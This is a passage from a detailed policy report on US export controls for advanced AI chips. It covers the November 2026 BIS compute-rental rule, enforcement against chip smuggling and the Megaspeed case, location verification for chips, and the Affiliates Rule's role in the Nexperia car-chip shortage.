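Holland & Knight describe a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates as well, although BIS's summary names only the other five countries. An earlier change explains the difference. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of the country groups whose members need licences for advanced chips and into a group of close partners, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The same rule let particular UAE organisations receive certain advanced chips without a licence.

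The November rule lists the UAE separately so that other buyers there do not escape the licence requirement. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that this listing applies only where the July rule would otherwise require a licence, and that BIS normally approves such applications. The listing therefore appears to preserve an existing requirement. The UAE is in a better position than the five newly listed countries, whose applications have no presumption of approval.

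### What 12 million TPP can do

The limit is the same for every kind of accelerator, so newer chips reach it in smaller numbers. National Law Review gives these equivalents.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

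The 758 H100s would fill 95 servers and draw about one megawatt, not counting cooling. BIS had suggested in its May 2025 guidance that data centres above 10 megawatts get particular scrutiny.

BIS says that this much computing power can train or run advanced models. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 758 H100s, so the limit is low enough to hinder a company trying to train a model like V3, which was among the best openly available models at the end of 2024.

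A cluster of 758 H100s would be far too small to train the largest models of 2026. At peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, it would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. A limit several times higher would still have stopped Chinese companies from renting the clusters that concern BIS most, and would have left more room for universities and ordinary businesses. But the lower limit BIS chose makes it harder for a Chinese company to assemble a large cluster from many small rentals.

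Because the limit covers all customers from these countries together, small users can lose access too. If one Chinese company already rents 700 H100s, the operator can rent only 57 more to other Chinese customers without a licence. An operator that wants to avoid applying for one would probably keep the large customer and turn the small ones away.

### Whether BIS can regulate rented computing

BIS told companies in 2009 that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Cloud companies relied on this advice for years. WilmerHale considers the November rule a significant exception to that advice and doubts that BIS has the legal power to impose every part of the rule.

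BIS bases its authority on the chips, which remain subject to the EAR wherever they are. That argument is strongest for new shipments, since BIS has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use the goods. It is also plausible for a data centre that starts serving Chinese companies after 19 November, because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer.

The legal case for requiring a licence is weakest when a data centre was already serving the customers concerned. Continuing to serve them changes nothing about its chips, and WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that a licence would lift. In practice BIS may not need such a prohibition, because it can refuse the operator new chips, and few data centres can do without those for long.

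The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the question by giving the Commerce Department authority over remote access to controlled technology through cloud services. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts. BIS had lobbied for it, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. That weakens BIS's present position, though Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already has.

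The October 2023 rule required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in China. BIS now says that, besides deliveries to such companies, this always covered cases where a Chinese company paid for the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises anyone who broke the rule, on this reading, to report it voluntarily.

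The older rule can affect much smaller data centres than the new one. If an operator has 500 H100s and rents 300 to a Chinese company, the company uses 60 percent of the capacity, which is above the older rule's 50 percent test, so BIS would have expected the chips' seller to have a licence. Those 300 H100s come to only 4.7 million TPP, well below the new limit of 12 million. A Chinese customer renting 1,000 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s would be far below the 50 percent test but above the new limit.

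The wording gives BIS some support, since buying chips "for" a company can mean buying them on its behalf. But little that BIS did before November suggests that it read the rule this way. It left its advice on computing services in place, and in May 2025 it described training for Chinese companies as a red flag without saying that some of it was already illegal. Morrison Foerster calls the claim "contestable", and a National Law Review article treats it as a retroactive ban. A company accused of breaking the 2023 rule could reasonably argue that it had no fair warning.

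Companies can't easily test the question in court beforehand, because the export control law exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary judicial review. They are more likely to raise it when defending against a penalty. An operator applying for a licence by 17 February has to tell BIS about its Chinese customers, and may reveal past rentals that BIS now considers violations.

### Costs for local users

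The five-country licence requirement affects local buyers with no connection to China. If a Thai university orders one server with eight H200s, the order totals about 127,000 TPP, roughly 1 percent of what Chinese companies may rent from a single data centre without a licence. The university's supplier still needs a licence unless one of the few remaining exceptions applies. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the order would have been exempt because it is less than half of one percent of the yearly allowance for small buyers. That allowance is gone, so small buyers in these five countries are worse off than they would have been under that rule.

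BIS took 62 days on average to process an application in 2025, which may be too long for a research grant or hospital project. The alternative is to rent from an American cloud company with a local data centre, because these companies can import chips without the new country licence. This favours them over Malaysian or Indonesian competitors, and a government that wants locally owned computing for its hospitals or public services still has to wait.

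Customer checks will also take up local businesses' time. A Singaporean start-up with a Chinese investor may have to prove who controls it, and a cautious operator may find it easier to turn it away. Operators will probably pass the cost of lawyers and screening on to all their customers.

If data centres in Southeast Asia lost all their Chinese customers, operators would need new customers for computing power equivalent to about 750,000 H100s. Rents might then fall, which could benefit some local users. But much of the capacity is in clusters larger than local companies need, and operators that borrowed to buy chips because they had long contracts with Chinese customers could fail. The outcome depends mainly on how many licences BIS grants.

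BIS expects only about a hundred more applications a year, according to ChinaTalk, covering buyers in five countries and data centres anywhere that have large Chinese customers. BIS may assume that American companies will buy most of the chips, or that many operators will drop their Chinese customers rather than apply.

### How governments and companies have responded

Chinese companies began preparing before the rule came out. Early in November, a large Chinese cloud provider discussed reserving Nvidia chips abroad, and smaller laboratories considered approaching operators in Southeast Asia, people familiar with the matter told Reuters, the Business Times reported. The companies feared that a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, would lead to tighter controls. Traders in China also started stockpiling restricted chips, so a limit on renting may increase demand for smuggled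 chips.

The rule could delay new Chinese models. Lin cites a person familiar with the operations of Moonshot, a Chinese developer, who says the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing power. Another developer, Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. The model was already late when Reuters reported on 26 November that the restrictions could push its release into 2027. The rule was only a week old by then, so it can't explain much of the existing delay. American companies had also been blocking Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models.

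Supporters of tighter controls welcomed the rule, but ChinaTalk questions whether the Commerce Department will enforce it, noting that a week later President Trump persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned over the scandal. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, which the rule does not cover because the chips have not been exported, although it expects BIS to address this.

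Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Such records would help Malaysia show that it cooperates with BIS, which is a factor in licence reviews. Countries that tolerate evasion risk being refused licences, and BIS has also threatened them with import restrictions and a lower status in the American export control system.

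## Detecting diversion and enforcing the rules

Diversion usually begins with a sale that looks lawful, and the goods move on later, in a country where American officials have no police powers. Sellers therefore do most of the checking, and BIS relies on their records, foreign governments and informants to detect evasion.

### Checks and penalties

The seller must find out who the customer is and what the goods are for, and look for "red flags", such as a buyer whose business has no obvious use for the product. BIS says a seller that finds one must investigate and, if doubts remain, should ask the agency for advice or apply for a licence. Deliberate ignorance is no defence, because the regulations treat being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it.

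BIS also visits buyers, either before it grants a licence or after the goods arrive. Officers carry out post-shipment visits for less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year, according to an audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026). So few visits could still work well if officers chose the riskiest shipments, but a second audit by the same office found weaknesses in how BIS selects high-risk shipments, records the results and follows up violations. In China, officers also need the government's agreement to each visit. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to start restricting a company if its government blocks a visit for 60 days.

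The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. Wilful violators can also go to prison for up to 20 years. In testimony to Congress, the Commerce Department (2026) called the financial penalties too low to deter violators. If a seller's profit on diverted chips is half the sale price and the fine is twice that price, the fine alone would deter the seller only if the chance of being caught were at least one in four. The risk of prison or of losing the goods lowers the chance needed, but the threat of prison deters companies less than smugglers.

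BIS can also put a company on the Entity List without proving a crime, if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens American security or foreign policy. It used the list heavily until 2025. It added 465 entries in 2023 but none from 9 October 2025 to late July 2026, according to the Senate Banking Committee letter. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, explain that the government paused export control actions affecting China after a trade truce in October 2025. Smugglers often change company names and intermediaries, so the list soon misses many of them if it isn't updated.

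The pause was a political choice. An interagency committee had approved at least 75 Chinese companies for listing, but the Commerce Department had not published their names, according to sources cited by Freifeld (2026).

### Staff and money

Funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, according to the Government Accountability Office, which criticised the agency for having no long-term workforce plan. Much of the new money went to enforcing controls on Russia. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) lists an average of 26 cases and 19 leads per enforcement agent. BIS asked for $303 million for fiscal year 2026 and received $235 million. It has asked for much more for 2027.

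| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The figures for the whole agency come from Torres (2026), *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, and those for enforcement come from Kessler (2026). Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, the request includes 290 more agents and 38 engineers, who would also decide whether a product needs a licence. Agents trained to investigate fraud can't easily judge whether a server exceeds a TPP threshold, so the engineers may be disproportionately important.

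The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025 and called this an 18-fold increase. That implies a baseline of only $18 million, yet Seagate alone agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei. The comparison therefore holds only against one year of low penalties and is a poor guide to enforcement under the Biden administration as a whole.

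The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Warehouse staff and data centre technicians see things that officials abroad cannot, but rewards this large would also attract weak tips, and BIS would need staff to sort through them.

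### The main cases

| Case | Conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence, July 2025 | Sold chip design tools to a Chinese military university, 2015–2021 | Agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million |
| Florida, November 2025 | Allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and tried to send newer chips through Thailand | Four people charged |
| Hao Global, December 2025 | Exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Company and owner pleaded guilty; more than $50 million in goods and cash seized |
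| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Sent chipmaking machines worth about $126 million to SMIC through South Korea | Settled for about $252 million |
| Supermicro co-founder and two others, March 2026 | Allegedly conspired to divert servers to China | Charged |

Chinese staff at Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, sold to the National University of Defense Technology under another name, although BIS had listed the university in 2015 over supercomputers believed to support work on nuclear weapons. The case fits the stated purpose of the controls better than most, because the buyer was military. Applied Materials paid a penalty of twice the value of its shipments, the most the law allows, for machines that went to SMIC in 2021 and 2022. SMIC also makes ordinary chips.

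Both companies paid their penalties about four years after the last illegal shipment. Penalties this late serve as a warning to other companies but do not recover the machines.

The charges in New York in March 2026 involve by far the largest sums. Prosecutors say the defendants arranged for a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of servers and had many of them sent on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in spring 2025. According to the indictment, they set out dummy servers for inspectors to count. Supermicro itself was not charged. These are allegations, but they show that inspectors learn little from counting servers without checking that each chip is real.

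The Commerce and Justice departments say the Trump administration has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. Singapore also charged three men with fraud in early 2025, in a case involving servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos oficializa la investigación contra Megaspeed* (2026). American officials suspect that it diverted chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and neither American department had announced charges against it as of 27 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

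The official account comes from a joint statement of 16 November by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. Justice then took over the criminal investigation. The statement does not say which rules Megaspeed may have broken or which chips are involved.

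Neither buying the chips nor renting them to Chinese customers was clearly illegal for a Singaporean company at the time. A prosecutor would probably have to show that Chinese owners controlled Megaspeed, that chips physically went to China, or that someone lied about the buyer.

Singapore's police found that Megaspeed's former chief executive had deliberately given false information to play down her role in the company, but they lacked the evidence to show that she had made false statements when buying servers, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*. They gave her a stern warning, and Singapore has barred her from entering while it investigates the company and six other people. Some American officials also suspect that she worked with Chinese intelligence. Beijing rejects this, Reuters could not verify it, and the US attorney general has said that investigators have reached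 no conclusion.

The dispute in Washington is about why Megaspeed was never added to the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted it listed for months and that "Commerce has the pen", according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell made a similar complaint in a letter of 15 November. The joint statement praises Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick but does not mention the Entity List.

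Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but that explanation is weak here because BIS agents had questioned Megaspeed's chief executive in person by June 2025. RedState, a conservative outlet, cites New York Times reporting that the Justice Department later asked the Commerce Department's agents to pause their work. Commerce says its agents followed procedure. The pause on listings that affected China may also have contributed, although Megaspeed is Singaporean.

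The delay mattered if Megaspeed could still get chips, because an Entity List entry would have bound every seller, while Nvidia's own list bound only Nvidia and the distributors that followed it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, says that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia's ban, and asks whether the ban covered its subsidiaries. Jensen Huang has defended Nvidia's dealings with the company, saying that Nvidia studied its deployments and "counted every one" of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. There is no public evidence that would let an outsider check either claim.

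### How many chips have been diverted

Researchers estimate smuggling either by adding up known deals and guessing how many remain hidden, or by comparing the chips sold in a region with the data centres there and treating any unexplained surplus as possible diversion.

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In June 2025 the center put the number of AI chips smuggled into China during 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. It drew heavily on press reports of individual deals, and the lower figure is close to what reporters had documented. Much of the gap between the lower figure and the median depends on judgements about how much smuggling goes unseen.

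In early 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, published an estimate covering all years through 2025 that measured computing power instead of counting chips. Its central figure was equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, with a range from roughly 290,000 to 1.6 million. This can't be compared directly with the 140,000 for 2024, because it covers more years and a newer chip can count as more than one H100. By TPP, a B200 equals about 2.3 H100s.

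Investigations of particular deals give other figures:

- The Financial Times found that about $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.
- Senator Mike Rounds's office, citing earlier reports, counts at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each.
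- C4ADS, an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, followed $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia chips through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, and linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases.

Converting dollar values into chip counts adds more uncertainty. A billion dollars buys about 40,000 chips at $25,000 each but only about 17,000 at $60,000, and black-market prices have covered at least that range, depending on the chip model and the server it is sold in.

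The C4ADS figures show how much an estimate of smuggling can depend on a single disputed case. C4ADS traced $13.4 million of chips along the route, while the $4.6 billion covers Megaspeed's purchases, which may have been lawful. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, the purchases come to 115,000 to 153,000 chips. Counting them all as smuggled would add roughly as many chips as the Center for a New American Security's median estimate for all of 2024. Estimates also vary because some analysts count chips that stay in Malaysia and serve Chinese customers over the internet as evasion, while others count them as rental.

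The evidence indicates that billions of dollars' worth of chips have been smuggled into China, and prosecutors have alleged smuggling on that scale in a single case. The exact share of China's computing power that comes from smuggled chips cannot be determined from this evidence.

### The dies that reached Huawei

The largest known leak involved dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the computing, rather than finished accelerators. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, although Huawei had been unable to order from TSMC since 2020. TSMC traced similar dies to orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. It stopped supplying Sophgo and told the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

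CSIS reported in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million such dies. Huawei's newer accelerator uses two, so that would be enough for a million accelerators, less any spoiled in packaging. DeepSeek's founder reportedly expected Huawei to make fewer than that in 2026, roughly 750,000. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, which is possible because the maximum penalty rises with the value of the goods.

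The foundry had relied on its customer's description of the chip. BIS's January 2025 rule explains that a dishonest designer can misstate a chip's performance, and the foundry may be unable to check. Its contract may forbid it to examine the design file, and the file may not be enough to determine performance. A customer can also order a modest die and have another company package several together. BIS's earlier warning sign, a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, missed some chips powerful enough to need a licence.

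The rule's presumption that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a therefore reverses the burden of proof. It holds, whatever the customer says, unless the transaction meets one of these tests:

- The designer is on a list of companies that BIS has approved, or meets BIS's criteria for an "authorized" designer.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that its transistor count is below the limit.
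- A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the packaging and confirms the count.

A foundry knows which process it used, and a packager can count the dies in a package, so neither has to rely on the customer's account of what the chip is for. Phone processors have around 20 billion transistors, well under the rule's limit of 30 billion. The rule mainly burdens newer designers of large chips, who have to show they can be trusted before a foundry will ship to them. BIS also added 16 companies to the Entity List that week, including Sophgo.

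The November 2026 rule makes the tests stricter. BIS says it gives designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption if they are in places that need a licence for advanced chips. The stated aim is to give Washington "critical oversight" of companies in those places that use factories in third countries.

Chip designers in Israel, a close American partner, can no longer become "authorized", according to Holland & Knight. A start-up with a large new chip must therefore first persuade BIS to add the company to the approved list, a decision BIS shares with other departments. A missed production slot can set a young company back by months. Designers of smaller chips, such as processors for car cameras, may still be able to use the transistor-count tests, depending on which ones BIS has left open to them. Israeli engineering centres owned by American companies should be largely unaffected, because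 the tests depend on where the designer is headquartered.

### Location verification

A foundry check cannot show where a finished accelerator is a year after delivery. Several members of Congress want chips to help verify their own location. In the method Transformer describes, a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server times the exchange.

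Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server within 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 200 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server. A faster radio link could cut this to about 17 milliseconds, still far too long for the chip to pass as one in Johor.

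The location estimate is more precise when the landmark servers are closer to the chip. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a 2-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not show which side of the border the chip was on. The method also assumes that nobody has copied the chip's key.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence than a fast one, because network congestion or an indirect route can also delay a reply. Taking the fastest of many replies removes most of these false alarms. A missing reply is harder to interpret. The chip may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off or in storage. A hospital or research institute may also keep its servers off the internet to protect patient data. An operator with a good explanation for a missing reply would need another way to prove it, such as an inspection.

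Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia.

#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would write this kind of check into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, but accounts of that version differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a release by the bill's supporters, says the bill requires location verification. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the bill does not force companies to add tracking technology or remote shut-off, accepts existing security practices and lets the Commerce Secretary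 waive some requirements.

On 3 December congressional leaders cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Eastland describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so companies could comply without using timing signals. Inventory monitoring would probably be easier to apply to older chips, but it relies on the people keeping the inventory to report honestly.

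Nvidia was the first to act, announcing on 30 November that neoclouds outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, must install its Fleet Intelligence software so that BIS can check the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 accelerators and that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for refusing. If estimates are right, Chinese companies rent the computing power of about 750,000 H100s in Southeast Asia alone, several times what the software covers.

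The software's cryptographic proof of identity works on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Nvidia may be able to add support for Hopper, because the H100 can sign such a proof and Transformer reports successful demonstrations with it.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The demonstrations and Nvidia's own product weaken the claim that it is infeasible, but a pilot with willing customers provides little evidence of how well the method works against a determined smuggler. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged the software unlikely to stop smuggling while customers could decline it. The new mandate removes that option only for the customers it covers, and a smuggler's shell company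 will not install the software.

Security specialists worry most about remote shut-off. A function that lets an American company disable a hospital's servers could also let a hacker do so, and Beijing has already accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in the H20. Location checks do not need such a function, and Nvidia's software has none. Foreign governments may still suspect that a tool that reports to Washington will later gain one. Nvidia has published the part of its code that runs on customers' servers, which lets those governments inspect the current version.

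The privacy objection is stronger against Nvidia's software than against the basic method. A landmark server collects only a particular chip's reply and the time it took. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on power, memory use and workload, and sends it to a service Nvidia runs. A cloud company might not want its main supplier to know how busy its machines are, since Nvidia could use that information to set prices. A law could avoid most of the privacy problem by requiring only the timed reply and limiting how long anyone may keep it.

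### Costs for lawful buyers

Enforcement affects many lawful buyers because sellers can't tell them apart from smugglers in advance. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of 1,000 companies ordering accelerators intend to divert the chips. A check that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would stop about 50 lawful buyers. When diverters are rare, most of the companies a check flags will be innocent unless it very rarely flags lawful buyers.

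A flagged buyer may have little recourse. A supplier can cut off a customer without a government notice or an entry on any list, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed. The Legal 500 advises companies that depend on one source of chips to prepare for such a hold. A company on the Entity List can ask BIS to remove it, but a company on a private list has to persuade the supplier. Landlords can also act on suspicion, as when Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre landlord ended its contract in April 2026 and gave 68 megawatts of capacity to another company.

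The Legal 500 expects suppliers to ask distributors and resellers for more evidence about end users, and to ask for it faster, because investigators can now request records of indirect sales from a manufacturer. A university that buys two servers through a local reseller may have to explain its research, funding and foreign partners to several companies. A large cloud company has staff for this, but a small clinic or start-up has to take time from other work. An order of a few chips may also not be worth the seller's effort.

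Location checks could ease some of these burdens. If a Malaysian buyer could show each month that its chips were still in Johor, BIS and Nvidia would have less reason to treat every Malaysian order as suspect. Buyers would benefit only if BIS licensed them faster or asked them fewer questions in return, and the November 2026 rule does neither for buyers in the five listed countries who agree to be checked.

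## Ownership rules, Chinese countermeasures and the car-chip shortage of 2025

An export control can also cause a shortage of chips it does not cover. In October 2025 carmakers began to run short of diodes and transistors, which typically cost a few cents each and are far too simple to fall under the controls on advanced chips. The supplier was Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner. Its deliveries failed after decisions by the American, Dutch and Chinese governments, beginning with an American rule on company ownership.

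### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, an Entity List entry covered a company and its branches in the same country, but not a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed that too. A listed company could therefore set up a new firm and order through it until BIS found the firm and published another rule to list it.

BIS closed this gap on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). A foreign company now faced the same restrictions as its listed owners if those owners held at least 50 percent of it, directly or through other companies.

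BIS adds together the shares held by different listed owners. In its example, listed Company A owns 35 percent of Company C and listed Company B owns 15 percent, so C is subject to the stricter of the two owners' restrictions. If C owns half of Company D, D is restricted as well, although A and B's combined indirect stake in D is only 25 percent.

If a listed party owns a significant share of a customer but less than 50 percent, that is a red flag and the exporter should check further. If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but does not know how much, it must find out, apply for a licence or find an exception. Liability is strict, so an exporter can break the rule without knowing who owns its customer. Checking the government's screening list is no longer enough, because the list does not name the subsidiaries.

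BIS took the 50 percent test from the US Treasury's financial sanctions and argued that exporters already trace ownership to comply with those sanctions. That is probably true of banks and large manufacturers, but less so of a small distributor that has never dealt with a sanctioned party. An affiliate can ask for an exemption, but the committee must vote unanimously to grant one, while it can add a company to the list by majority vote.

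BIS expected the rule to produce 245 more licence applications and 35 more appeals a year. At its estimates of 29.4 minutes per application and 15 hours per appeal, that is about 645 hours of paperwork, or a third of one full-time job. The 245 applications would add less than 1 percent to the number BIS processed in 2025. The estimate leaves out the hours exporters spend tracing ownership, the sales they abandon because tracing it costs more than the order is worth, and anything a foreign government might do in response.

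The rule was in force for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. The same document provided for the rule's return (Federal Register, 2025). *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. Unless BIS acts again, the restrictions will then return without a new rule.

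BIS said it was suspending all the changes made by the Affiliates Rule, including the part of the regulations that contains the new red flag. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) nevertheless advises exporters that the duty to investigate ownership still applies.

### How the car parts stopped

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, grew out of the chip division of Philips. Wingtech, a listed Chinese company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, then sent many of them to its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, to be cut up, packaged and tested. A diode made in Hamburg could therefore travel to China and back before it reached a German car factory. Before the dispute,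 about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from the Dongguan plant, a manager at the Chinese unit said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, citing the risk that goods would reach China's military, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025). The listing did not cover Nexperia, which was a separate legal entity. But a 50 percent rule would cover it, and the Dutch government was already seeking an exemption. In June 2025 American officials told the Dutch that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, to get one, according to minutes quoted in a Dutch court ruling.

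On 30 September, a day after the Affiliates Rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia. No minister had used the act since 1952, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The government accused Nexperia's chief executive of improperly moving product assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. According to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order*, the order barred Nexperia and its 30 subsidiaries, branches and offices from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. Normal production could continue.

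Nexperia's other directors had gone separately to the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam court that hears company disputes. The court suspended Zhang the day after the minister's order, according to *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle* (Jha, 2025). In rulings on 7, 8 and 13 October, listed by Loyens & Loeff, it also placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under a court-appointed administrator.

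Nexperia said China's commerce ministry responded on 4 October by barring the company's Chinese plants and subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts. Carmakers learned of the problem over the following two weeks. A control unit cannot be finished if one part is missing, and carmakers could not quickly switch to another firm's diodes because their electronics suppliers test and approve each part for each circuit, which can take months.

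Honda forecast the largest loss of any carmaker that gave a figure. At the end of October it stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, and cut production in the United States and Canada. In November, while parts were still scarce, it told investors to expect about 110,000 fewer vehicles in North America and a loss of 150 billion yen (about $1 billion) in operating profit. Nissan made smaller cuts in Japan, the German parts maker Bosch put some factory staff on shorter hours, and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers.

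Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a one-year trade truce. As part of the truce, China promised to allow exports of Nexperia's parts, and it began granting exemptions for civilian buyers in November. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order as a gesture of goodwill.

Deliveries did not return to normal, because Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations were no longer working together. The Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the Chinese unit had not paid. Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia China claims to be making chips using 12-inch wafers* places the halt before China's export ban, but the company's letters to customers date it to 26 October, three weeks after the ban. Honda had to suspend production at plants in China and Japan for several days around the new year.

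### Which decision caused the shortage

China's commerce ministry caused the first wave of stoppages by banning the export of Nexperia parts made in Dongguan. Nexperia's plants were running normally on 3 October, as far as is publicly known, and the Dutch order had not interfered with production.

The later shortages came from the split inside Nexperia. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, a summary of its ruling of 11 February 2026, says that a rift opened between the Chinese and the other divisions after the court's measures of October 2025. The rift severely disrupted production. Headquarters' halt to wafer shipments and the Chinese unit's refusal to follow its instructions both prolonged the rift.

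The Affiliates Rule had little direct effect on supply. A temporary licence covered shipments to affiliates in close partner countries, including the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, until 28 November or 1 December 2025 (BIS's document gives both dates). It did not cover the Dongguan plant, so American suppliers immediately needed licences to send machines and spare parts there. But nothing published suggests that a missing American part stopped a production line at the plant in the six weeks before BIS suspended the rule.

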